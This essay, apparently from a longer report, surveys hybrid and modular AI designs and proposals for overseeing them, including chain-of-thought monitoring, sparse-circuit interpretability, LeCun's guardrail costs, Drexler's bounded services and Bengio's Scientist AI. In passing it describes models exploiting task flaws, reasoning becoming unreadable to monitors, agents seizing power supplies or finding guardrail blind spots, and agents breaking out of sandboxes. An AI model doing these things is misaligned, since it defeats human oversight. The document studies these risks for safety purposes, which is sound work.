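Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he was "very interested in hybrid systems" when asked whether a system with a lot of hand-coding could count as general intelligence. He named AlphaGo and AlphaFold as examples, though the parts that people designed are quite different in the two systems.

In AlphaGo, DeepMind's engineers wrote the search. One network suggested promising moves, and another estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained them on human games and on games that AlphaGo played against itself. The search decided which line of play to examine next by choosing the move with the highest value of

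Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the lines already examined after that move, P is the probability the first network gave the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has a Q of 0.55, a P of 0.4 and 80 tries, so its value is 0.55 + 4/81, or 0.60. Move B has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.1 and 5 tries, so its value is 0.50 + 1/6, or 0.67. The search tries B next, although A has the better average result, because B has been tried so few times.

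Go suits this division unusually well. Its rules give the exact result of every move, so the errors that build up in a learned world model don't arise. The rules also determine who won each finished game, and the program can generate as many games as its developers have the compute to run.

In chess, a hand-written search can be good enough to make a large network unnecessary. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* describes how Leela, a program that learned from self-play with a large network, overtook the older Stockfish around 2019. Stockfish had an excellent search but judged positions by hand-written rules. Its developers replaced those rules with a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's. The small network was fast enough for Stockfish to keep looking much further ahead than Leela. Stockfish has been the top program since 2020, and it runs on a phone.

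The essay uses this as evidence against Sutton's bitter lesson, but the example only partly contradicts it. Search is one of the two general methods Sutton recommends, and Stockfish improved when its developers removed human chess knowledge. The example does count against the idea that the learned part always has to be as large as possible.

### Geometry in AlphaFold

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. The 2020 version starts with an ordinary database search for related proteins. If two positions tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network then combines this evidence with a table that describes every pair of positions.

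The designers built geometry into how the network updates this table. If position A is 5 units from C, and C is 4 units from B, then A and B can't be more than 9 units apart. So the network updates its description of each pair using triangles that include a third position. It still has to learn the distances, but this design makes it easy to learn ones that fit together.

DeepMind trained the network as a whole, from the input evidence to the predicted shape, so AlphaFold is less of an assembled system than AlphaGo. Its use of triangles is an inductive bias, much like a convolutional network's filters. This bias is valuable because data is scarce. Each training structure came from laboratory work that could take months or years, so researchers can't quickly collect vastly more. The same geometry holds for every protein, so the assumption remains correct as the training set grows.

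### Language models with proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. Lean is the best known. A language model can write a proof in Lean's language, submit it, and use the error messages to try again. People designed the language and the small core program that accepts or rejects proofs, but the model decides how to approach the problem.

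The checker makes a system useful even when most of its attempts fail. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt and that attempts are independent. After 500 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of having found at least one correct proof, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.007. The checker can discard the failures automatically, so nobody has to search through hundreds of wrong proofs, and the system can use the correct ones as training data.

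DeepMind's AlphaProof was an early success for this approach. In 2024, together with a system for geometry, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and this translation step is the method's main weakness. Lean can verify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't verify that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

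### Agents built around a language model

Scaffolds revived much of the vocabulary of the old cognitive architectures. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA), a 2023 paper by Sumers, Yao and colleagues, uses Soar's concepts to describe agents built around a language model. In this framework, working memory holds the current situation. Long-term memory holds past episodes, facts, and procedures, which include both the model's weights and the agent's code. The agent can act on the outside world or internally, by retrieving a memory, reasoning or storing something new. In each cycle, it proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. This cycle closely resembles Soar's, but a single model can propose and rate actions for almost any task without hand-written rules.

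A typical coding scaffold in 2026 is simpler than the full framework. To fix a bug, it works roughly like this:

1. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, a list of tools and the bug report.
2. The model replies with a command, such as a search for the faulty function.
3. The scaffold runs the command, after asking a person if the action needs permission, and adds the output to the model's input.
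4. The model reads the output and chooses the next command. It goes on like this until it has edited the code and run the tests.
5. If the input becomes too long, the scaffold has the model summarise it or save notes to a file.

The input serves as working memory and the files as long-term memory. Nobody has divided the job into a module that finds bugs and a module that repairs them.

Coding agents need less scaffolding than they did in 2024. That year, Princeton researchers released SWE-agent, which gave the model special commands for searching and for viewing a file one section at a time, and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors. With the same GPT-4 model, it fixed clearly more bugs in real software than an agent with only an ordinary command line. A year later, the same group released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about a hundred lines of code and whose only tool is the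 command line. With the stronger models of 2025, it did nearly as well as much more elaborate scaffolds. The special commands had mostly made up for weaknesses that later models no longer had. Developers had also begun to train models on this kind of work, so the models could do some of what the scaffold used to do for them.

The case for extra modules remains strongest for long-term memory. In *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025), Wheeler and Jeunen, who work for a company that automates customer messages, argue that a language model cannot learn from one session to the next on its own. They propose using the language model only to write messages and adding a separate learner that records which ones work for each customer and chooses the next one. The learner randomly draws a plausible success rate for each option, based on that option's record so far, and picks the option with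 the highest draw. An option with 1 success in 2 tries will sometimes beat one with 40 in 100, because its true rate could still be much higher.

This division makes sense when feedback is delayed and ambiguous, since a customer who closes an app may be annoyed or just busy. Wheeler and Jeunen accept that it brings back the old problem of coordinating modules and containing their errors. Notes in a file can also give an agent some memory without a separate learner, though the model then has to decide what is worth writing down. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that nobody had yet solved continual learning, in which the model itself changes with use. If somebody does, the separate learner may become unnecessary, as SWE-agent's editor did.

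### When designed parts are worth the trouble

The most successful of these systems do tasks that, unlike tidying a kitchen, divide into the same parts every time. Every Go position requires choosing which moves to examine and judging who is ahead, and every drive requires finding out what is on the road before deciding where to go.

They also have an interface where a program or a person can catch mistakes. A proof checker does this almost perfectly. Software tests are less reliable because faulty code can pass them. Waymo's validation layer is also weaker than a proof. It can reject a path that would hit a pedestrian the system has detected, but it may not help if every earlier part missed the pedestrian.

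The reasons for designing parts otherwise differ. AlphaFold needed built-in geometry because data was scarce. Waymo keeps its readable outputs and its validator because a mistake can kill someone and the company has to convince others that its cars are safe. In Go, data is unlimited and losing harms no one, but exact rules made search very effective. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* adds that the objective has to be easy to measure, which holds for chess but rarely for office work. An easily measured objective favours learning as much as design, so it doesn't explain why people would still divide a system by hand.

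Even where these conditions hold, the hand-designed share of the system has tended to shrink. Waymo replaced many perception modules with a few large networks, Stockfish no longer uses its hand-written evaluation of positions, and coding agents have lost most of their special commands. The hand-designed parts that remain mostly search through options or check results, such as Stockfish's search, Lean's proof-checking kernel and the permission step in a coding scaffold.

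## Reading what passes between modules

Waymo's readable lists reflect a wider argument that people could oversee modular agents more easily by reading what the modules pass to one another. In *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, Luthra (2026) argues that engineers could independently inspect and debug the output of each module in a proposed system with separate modules for vision, sound and language.

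### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, used the recorded data to reconstruct how the software had classified the woman:

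| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
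| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar detected the woman when the car was still more than 100 metres away. The record suggests that the main problem was the step between classification and path prediction. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and could no longer calculate its direction of travel. It treated a newly classified object as stationary, or predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

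By a rough calculation from the braking limits in the report, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. At its speed, it covered that distance in a little over two seconds, so a correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have been early enough. The software recognised the emergency at 1.2 seconds, but delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. Its rules then allowed hard braking only if that could prevent the collision entirely. It no longer could, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently.

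Because these were separate steps with readable outputs, engineers could fix particular rules. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

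However, people studied this record only after the crash. The operator's tablet showed the route and the car's movement but not the changing classifications, and the operator was looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. Even an attentive person could hardly have followed a label that changed several times in about a second. Only another program could have reacted in time. The car had Volvo's built-in emergency braking, but by design it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

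The record explained the crash so well partly because the path predictor followed written rules about each object's class, so investigators were reading a label that the predictor had used. When both modules are learned, a reader may learn much less from the label.

### Modules that do a different job

Neural module networks, which assemble small learned networks into a program for each question, seem easy to read. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, filters out the ones that aren't black, and checks whether the two counts match. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the modules did these jobs on NLVR2, a task in which a system has to decide whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images.

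In one example, a network correctly answered "false" to the sentence about dogs, although its "find" module had missed one of them. Someone reading the program would have expected "find" to mark every dog, but training had merged finding and filtering into a single step. The network learned only from final answers, and the merged step produced the right one.

To measure how common this was, experts marked the correct objects for each step in 536 examples. A module assigns a probability to every candidate box in an image, and Subramanian and colleagues counted a box as chosen if its probability was above 50%. The box matched an object if the area they shared was more than half of the total area they covered. Suppose that an image contains five dogs, and "find" chooses four boxes, three of which match different dogs. Its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/5. The faithfulness score combines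 the two:

F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

A perfect module would score 1. In this test, the highest possible average was 0.89, because the candidate boxes didn't cover every object.

| Version | Accuracy of final answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Modules with a flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules with a restricted counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
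| Restricted counter, plus practice on labelled objects | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with other words hidden from each module | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The network with the least faithful modules gave the most accurate answers of the four. People had supplied the correct program for every sentence, so translation errors can't explain its modules' low faithfulness.

The flexible counter received image features as well as the boxes selected by earlier modules, so it could find and count the objects by itself. Training therefore did little to teach "find" its task. The restricted counter received only the boxes and their probabilities, so it could count correctly only if the earlier modules selected the right boxes. Training on labelled objects then taught "find" and "filter" their tasks directly.

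Hiding the other words in the input also kept one module from doing another's work. In a transformer, the vector for "car" in the phrase "red car" also contains information about "red". A "find" module that receives only the vector for "car" can therefore find just the red cars, leaving "filter" with nothing to do. In one test, a module meant to find llamas marked none, apparently because its vector also contained information about the word "eating" and none of the llamas were eating. When the researchers removed the other words from the input, the module found the llamas.

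Even the most faithful version reached only about half of the possible score, and its reliability varied widely between objects. The "find" module scored 0.71 on average for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins. Someone who had checked it on common objects would have trusted its output for rare ones too much.

### Information that leaks through a label

Concept bottleneck models have a stricter interface. One network scores each concept in a list of named concepts, such as the probability that a bird has black wings. A second network predicts the species from those scores. People can read the scores and correct them. Changing "black wings" from 0.3 to 1, for example, may change the predicted species.

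But a score can carry more information than its name suggests. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) showed this with handwritten digits. A network was trained to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s. The correct answer to both was always no, so the correct answers gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network that received only the two scores got 69% of odd-or-even questions right, when guessing would have got 50%.

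These invented scores for "is a 4" show how this can happen:

| Digit in the image | Score for "is a 4" | What a person would read | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.20 | Not a 4 | Odd |
| 7 | 0.08 | Not a 4 | Odd |
| 6 | 0.03 | Not a 4 | Even |
| 0 | 0.01 | Not a 4 | Even |

All four scores mean "no", but they also reflect how much each digit looks like a 4. If the second network labels everything above 0.05 as odd, it gets all four right. This extra information is called *leakage*. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, it appeared even though the first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced.

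Training the two networks together can make leakage worse. In another experiment, the task was to say whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had named concepts for only the first two. The answer is yes if both of those are positive and no if neither is. If only one is positive, which happens half the time, the answer depends on the third number. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting as half. With accurate yes-or-no labels for the first two numbers, the two cases tie when each has exactly one positive number among those two. This happens a quarter of the time, so the best possible AUC is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875.

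The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so it must have passed information about the third number through the two scores. It could have used 0.7 for "the first is positive and the third is not" and 0.95 for "both are positive". A person would read 0.7 as a less confident "yes" about the first number.

Mahinpei and colleagues warn of similar mistakes in medicine. If a model's score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, a doctor may conclude that tremors are strong evidence of the disease in those patients, when the prediction actually depends on other information in the score. Rounding scores to yes or no removes much of this leaked information, but many rounded scores together can still carry information beyond the concepts they are named for.

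### Written reasoning in language models

A large language model has no designed boundary between planning and acting. But many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. People or other programs can read this text, so it works somewhat like an interface. It is more flexible than a fixed list of objects because it can mention anything the model can put into words.

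*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why the text can reveal what a model is doing. First, information in a transformer moves upwards through the layers, and it can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then takes it in as input. A model with 60 layers can do at most 60 layers of processing in a row before the result has to pass through the text, so long plans have to leave some trace there. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This has already helped researchers catch misbehaviour, since models that exploited a flaw in a task sometimes wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" first.

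The second reason gives much weaker protection, because a tendency can disappear with further training. Even the first doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. Models mostly use words in their ordinary sense because they learned from human writing, but they could come to use them in other ways, much as a concept score can carry a hidden signal. Korbak and colleagues list several developments that could cause this or make the reasoning disappear:

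- Training that rewards only correct final answers gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning readable.
- Training the reasoning itself to look acceptable may produce text that no longer reflects how the model reaches its decisions.
- New architectures may reason in vectors and write nothing down.

A harmful action that needs little reasoning may also leave no trace in the text, so harmless-looking text isn't strong evidence that a model is safe. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of leading models, which found that many properties that make misbehaviour detectable are weakening, some faster than expected.

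### Circuits inside a network

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity directly. Attribution patching, which Han and colleagues used on models with up to 123 billion parameters, identifies the neurons that matter most for a task but doesn't show how they perform it. An explanation also has to describe what each neuron does and how the neurons are connected.

Ordinary models are very hard to understand because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things and has a great many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI to be easier to understand. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks in Python code. These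 circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss.

One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model did this in two steps:

1. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One indicates that there is a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention mechanism uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

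The full circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. When Gao and colleagues fixed all the other units at their average activity, the model still did the task almost perfectly.

Another circuit led to a testable prediction. To decide whether a list in the code was inside another list, the model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts new failures, including some in other models, is much more useful for oversight than one that only accounts for known behaviour.

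Each explanation took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits in this detail, chosen because they looked simple. At that rate, explaining 10,000 behaviours would take one person more than 40 years, unless software did most of the work. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues had not found a way to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping their circuits readable, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

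A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained one by one, which isn't true of ordinary models. Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned translations between their layers, so that people could study the sparse model instead of the original. The results were preliminary. For now, researchers can explain small models in detail and find important parts of large ones, but they can't read a large model the way investigators read the Uber record.

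### What readability costs

All these interfaces are easier to read when designers restrict what can pass through them, but the restrictions can make a system less capable. In the image module networks, they lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. Subramanian and colleagues found a similar drop in a module network that answered questions about written passages. One of its modules could answer directly from the passage, with no intermediate steps. Removing this shortcut lowered the error in the other modules' outputs from 9.5 to 6.9, but the network's score on the questions also fell, from 63.5 to 60.8.

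Accuracy can fall much more when the interface can't express something important. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared two models that identify bird species, each with only 22 named concepts. In the strict model, the second network trained on the true concept labels, so it couldn't learn to use leaked information. This model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. The other model could also pass 500 unlabelled numbers to its second network, and it identified 73.3% correctly.

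Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such leakage can be harmless if people can still correct the model. The leaky model's training included identifying birds with all its named concepts set to their true values, so it learned to rely on them. When people corrected its concepts, its accuracy improved. For each species, the leaky and strict models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, almost as many as two strict models trained from different random starting points. Leaky models without suitable training could become almost impossible to correct.

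This is a good argument for allowing some leakage when people mainly need to supply facts, as when a doctor confirms that an X-ray shows bone spurs. It is less reassuring for someone who has to find out why a system failed, because the cause may lie in the 500 unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may make corrections unreliable when a model encounters data unlike its training data.

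Each token of written reasoning takes computation, so shorter reasoning uses less. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. Another language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer). On difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.794 to 3.480.

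Anwar and colleagues then recovered part of the loss with further training. For each question, the model produced several pieces of reasoning, each with its own answer. The training rewarded reasoning that made its own answer more probable than the other pieces did. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average across all the pieces, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Reasoning that would fit any answer equally well gets no reward. The training recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On math contest problems, those figures were only 24% and 73%. The ratings measure how well the text accounts for the answer, so they can't rule out that the model also relied on reasoning it never wrote down.

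Some restrictions don't reduce performance. When Subramanian and colleagues gave the text network extra training on the numbers and dates that its modules should pick out, the error in the modules' outputs fell from 11.2 to 6.5, and the score on the questions rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Similar training also helped with new kinds of question. With it, a network trained on questions about maximums scored 78.3 on questions about minimums, up from 32.3. The image networks showed no such benefit, and the least faithful one tended to generalise best. NS-VQA's strict table of objects also didn't limit its performance on CLEVR, because the table had a column for every property the questions were about.

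A readable interface therefore has little drawback when designers can list in advance what later modules will need, which nobody can do for a general agent. Waymo avoids the drawback because its main networks exchange learned vectors, and the readable lists only accompany them. But if the car fails to stop for a pedestrian who was on the list, engineers can't learn from the list what the next network did with the vectors.

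## Setting and limiting the goals of a modular agent

Engineers may be able to control an agent even when they can't tell what one of its learned networks does with another's output. Supporters of modular agents argue that people could write down such an agent's goals in one place and restrict what each part can do. A large language model has no such place, and whatever goals it pursues come from its training and the text in its input.

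### Guardrails in LeCun's cost module

The agent that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 would choose its actions by predicting their results and minimizing a cost. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, split this cost into two kinds of term. A task objective, T, measures how far the agent would end up from its goal. Guardrail objectives, G, are safety terms that people fix in advance and the agent can't change. They apply to every state that the world model predicts along the way:

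total cost = T(final state) + Σ G(state at step t)

Suppose that a robot has to carry a pot of boiling water to a table while a child plays nearby. With invented costs, its options might look like this:

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight past the child | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Walk around the sofa | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay where it is | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The robot walks around the sofa. If its owners want it to keep further away from children, engineers can change one term in G without retraining the rest. LeCun therefore calls such agents "safe by construction". In April 2026 he told an audience that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026).

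LeCun also argued that language models can't be made safe in this way, because their errors compound from token to token. If each token has a 0.1% chance of making the answer irreversibly wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct only 37% of the time. But this calculation assumes that mistakes can't be corrected later and that the error rate doesn't fall as models improve. Current models write working programs and correct proofs many thousands of tokens long, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

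The guardrails can fail if the agent adds up its costs, because a large enough benefit to the task can outweigh a safety term. If the detour around the sofa had cost 15 instead of 5, the robot would have walked past the child. Engineers could make the guardrails absolute limits instead, but then they have to be sure that G is right.

For a robot arm, G might be a limit on measured force. For a general agent, G would have to recognise harm to people in any situation, and LeCun hasn't specified how to write such a function. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to the architecture in reply to Steven Byrnes, who had argued that the design has an unsolved alignment problem. LeCun's 2022 proposal says that the fixed costs might include equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity, as well as social drives such as enjoyment of people's company and praise. Hunger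 could be a reading of the battery level. An agent that minimises hunger over the long run has a reason to take control of its power supply so that nobody can ever refuse to recharge it.

The social drives don't clearly counteract this. One way to build them would be to have people rate videos for how happy the humans in them look, train a network on the ratings, and freeze it inside the cost module. The network might give its highest score to people who are drugged and endlessly thanking the robot. Freezing the network prevents the agent from changing the score, but doesn't make the score correct. Freezing can also cause new errors, because if the world model keeps learning, the vectors it uses to represent a happy person may change, and the frozen network would then score them incorrectly.

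The planner makes any such error more dangerous because it searches for plans with a low cost. Suppose that G fails to detect the danger in only one of every 10,000 dangerous plans. A planner that evaluates a million dangerous plans will find about 100 that look safe, and will choose one of them if it has a lower cost than the plans that are safe. Something similar has happened in practice, though only in a game, when the Doom controller learned to exploit its simulator. LeCun's lecture lists learning cost modules and planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. The agent could plan for the worst case that its world model allows, which would help with uncertainty but not with dangers that the model leaves out.

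More broadly, LeCun proposes aligning such agents by trial and error in sandboxes, which are closed test environments. In the lecture, he compares designing objectives to making laws. Legislators amend laws when people find loopholes, and engineers could replace a faulty guardrail in the next version if the fault shows up in testing and the sandbox contains the agent. LeCun doubts that today's sandboxes are secure enough. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents, such as the one in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said the incidents were preventable and that "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed".

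AMI Labs, LeCun's company, hasn't shown a general agent with guardrails of this kind, so "safe by construction" remains a claim about a design.

### Many bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions whether general intelligence has to take the form of an agent. It proposes comprehensive AI services, which replace a single agent with a large collection of systems that each perform a task, such as translating, designing a part or checking a design. Developing new services is itself a service, so the collection can grow to cover any task for which there is demand. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes a service as something that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler said that agents in this picture "are not central, they are products".

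Drexler would have people limit each system by controlling what information and resources go in and what comes out. Inside, the system can be an opaque network trained end to end. A translation service, for example, may need to know a great deal about the world to translate well, but it only receives a text and returns a text. It has no money to spend and no need to remember earlier customers. In this respect the proposal is compatible with monolithic models, because limiting a system's powers doesn't require designing its internal parts by hand.

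How people train a service also matters. An adviser rewarded whenever its clients get good results can earn more reward by manipulating them into choosing whatever makes it look good. Drexler suggests optimizing advice for the results that would follow if the client took a given action, but not for whether the client takes it. Such an adviser can list options with their drawbacks and risks and leave the choice to people. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages appeal for the wrong reasons.

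Services that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. Suppose a purchasing service may spend at most $1,000 per order, and a planning service can only make suggestions. If a plan requires $50,000 of equipment, the planning service can suggest 50 orders of $1,000 each. Neither service has exceeded its limit, but together they have made a purchase that nobody approved. Engineers can add a monthly limit, but with hundreds of services they would have to foresee a very large number of combinations. Drexler grants that the approach only mitigates the problem of controlling general agents, and that avoiding agent-like behaviour in the whole collection needs further study. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, accepted that services could be easier to control but still worried that malicious people would misuse them.

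Drexler responds to the worry about combinations by arguing that services can check one another, and that collusion between them is fragile and easy to disrupt. How much this checking helps depends on how different the checkers are. Three checkers that each miss 10% of harmful plans will all miss the same plan only 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they are copies of one language model with the same blind spots. Since a handful of large models now do most of this kind of work, independent checkers may be hard to find.

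The proposal has been a poor forecast so far. Drexler wrote that general agents would offer "no compelling value", but companies now sell large general models as agents. Some of Drexler's advice survives in the scaffolds around these models, which restrict what an agent can do without permission. Nobody has built the full collection of services, so its overall safety is untested.

### Proofs about a model of the world

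David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a stricter proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires three parts: a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether a plan or controller meets the specification in that world model. The verifier may prove that harm can't happen, or that its probability is below some limit. People have to trust these three parts, but not the AI that produced the plan.

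A warehouse robot shows how this might work:

1. The world model says that the robot needs one second to stop and travels 1 metre in that time, and that workers move at up to 2 metres per second.
2. The specification says that the robot must never be closer than 1 metre to a worker.
3. The verifier considers the worst case. While the robot stops, the gap can shrink by 1 + 2 = 3 metres, so the robot is safe if it starts braking whenever a worker comes within 4 metres.

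The proof is correct, but it only covers the world that the model describes. A worker who runs at 5 metres per second reaches the robot before it stops. The specification also doesn't mention boxes, so a plan in which the robot knocks one onto somebody 3 metres away would pass.

Engineers can make the world model more cautious. If it allows for workers running at 5 metres per second, the robot has to start braking when it is 7 metres from them, and in a narrow, busy warehouse it may hardly move. Allowing for more possibilities makes the model's guarantees more likely to hold in reality, but fewer useful plans can pass.

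The approach works well today where the world model is exact or nearly exact, as with proof checkers in mathematics. Nobody has a detailed enough model of a household or a hospital to support this kind of proof, and "harm" is far harder to formalise than a distance in metres.

### A predictor with no goals

Bengio's own proposal from 2025, the Scientist AI, drops the demand for proof about each action. It separates understanding the world from acting in it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system with three stages:

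1. Ingest. Software rewrites the training data so that claims are kept apart from facts. A newspaper's statement that a drug is safe becomes "this newspaper claimed, on this date, that the drug is safe".
2. Predict. A network, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given the data. It can answer directly, or a second model can propose intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, which the Predictor also evaluates.
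3. Deploy. Ordinary code decides whether to release the answer. Any actions, such as searching or using tools, also go through this code.

The first stage is meant to stop the system from imitating people. A language model trained on the sentence "I don't want to be shut down" may learn to produce such sentences in similar situations. The Predictor would instead treat the sentence as evidence about whoever wrote it.

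The second safeguard is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it. Suppose a system predicts that a bank will fail, and the bank then fails because customers who heard the prediction withdrew their money. If training rewarded predictions that came true in this way, the system could learn to make predictions that cause themselves to come true. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, so it never gets this reward.

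The code in the third stage uses the Predictor as a guardrail. It compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), if the system acts with the log-odds if it abstains. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.001% if the system withholds an answer and 0.1% if it gives one. The log-odds are −11.5 and −6.9, a difference of 4.6, so with a threshold of 2, the code withholds the answer. But because the limit is relative, it allows a larger increase in the probability of harm when that probability is already high. If the probability of harm is 1% without the answer, a threshold of 2 would permit an answer that raises it to almost 7%.

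Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Roughly, serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If harm required wrong answers to 20 particular questions, and the Predictor had an independent 10% chance of getting each one wrong, the probability of it getting all 20 wrong would be 10⁻²⁰. Few possible Predictors have such a pattern of errors, and training does not reward it.

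Much depends on whether a trained network's errors are close to independent. NS-VQA's errors on swapped colours came mostly from one shortcut in its scene parser. A similar shortcut in how the Predictor estimates danger could produce all 20 wrong answers at once. The Predictor also has to model people who deceive and scheme, so it must contain much of the knowledge that scheming requires. Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting a liar's behaviour is different from lying, and that without a reward for consequences, nothing in training favours harmful errors over others. That makes a dangerous Predictor less likely, but how much less depends on assumptions that only experiments can test.

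The guarantee is also limited in scope. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads this work, says that it doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor. The guardrail can judge safety only from what can be inferred from the data, so it will let a new hazard through if the data contains no hint of it. An agent that proposes thousands of actions and keeps the ones the guardrail accepts would tend to find the guardrail's mistakes, just as LeCun's planner would find mistakes in a cost module.

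By late 2026, work on the Scientist AI has produced a mathematical argument and a list of experiments to test it, but not a full working system. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the software that separates claims from facts, but they don't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. These models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity and in which sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Because one kind of disturbance resembles a technique used in training, a model might be able to recognise when it is being trained. This finding is relevant to the risk the Scientist AI is meant to avoid, but the experiments don't test its design. LawZero's nearest practical aim is to use the Predictor to monitor other companies' agents and block harmful actions, which would be a much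 smaller step than replacing those agents.

### General systems written as ordinary code

Another idea, which its supporters call constructability, is to have language models write a capable system as ordinary code. Each new ability would be a proposed change that people and programs could review, test, and accept or reject. The system could still contain small neural networks for narrow jobs, such as recognising petals, but nobody would release the large model that wrote the code. If reviewers didn't want a household robot to be able to fight, they could leave out the function for fighting.

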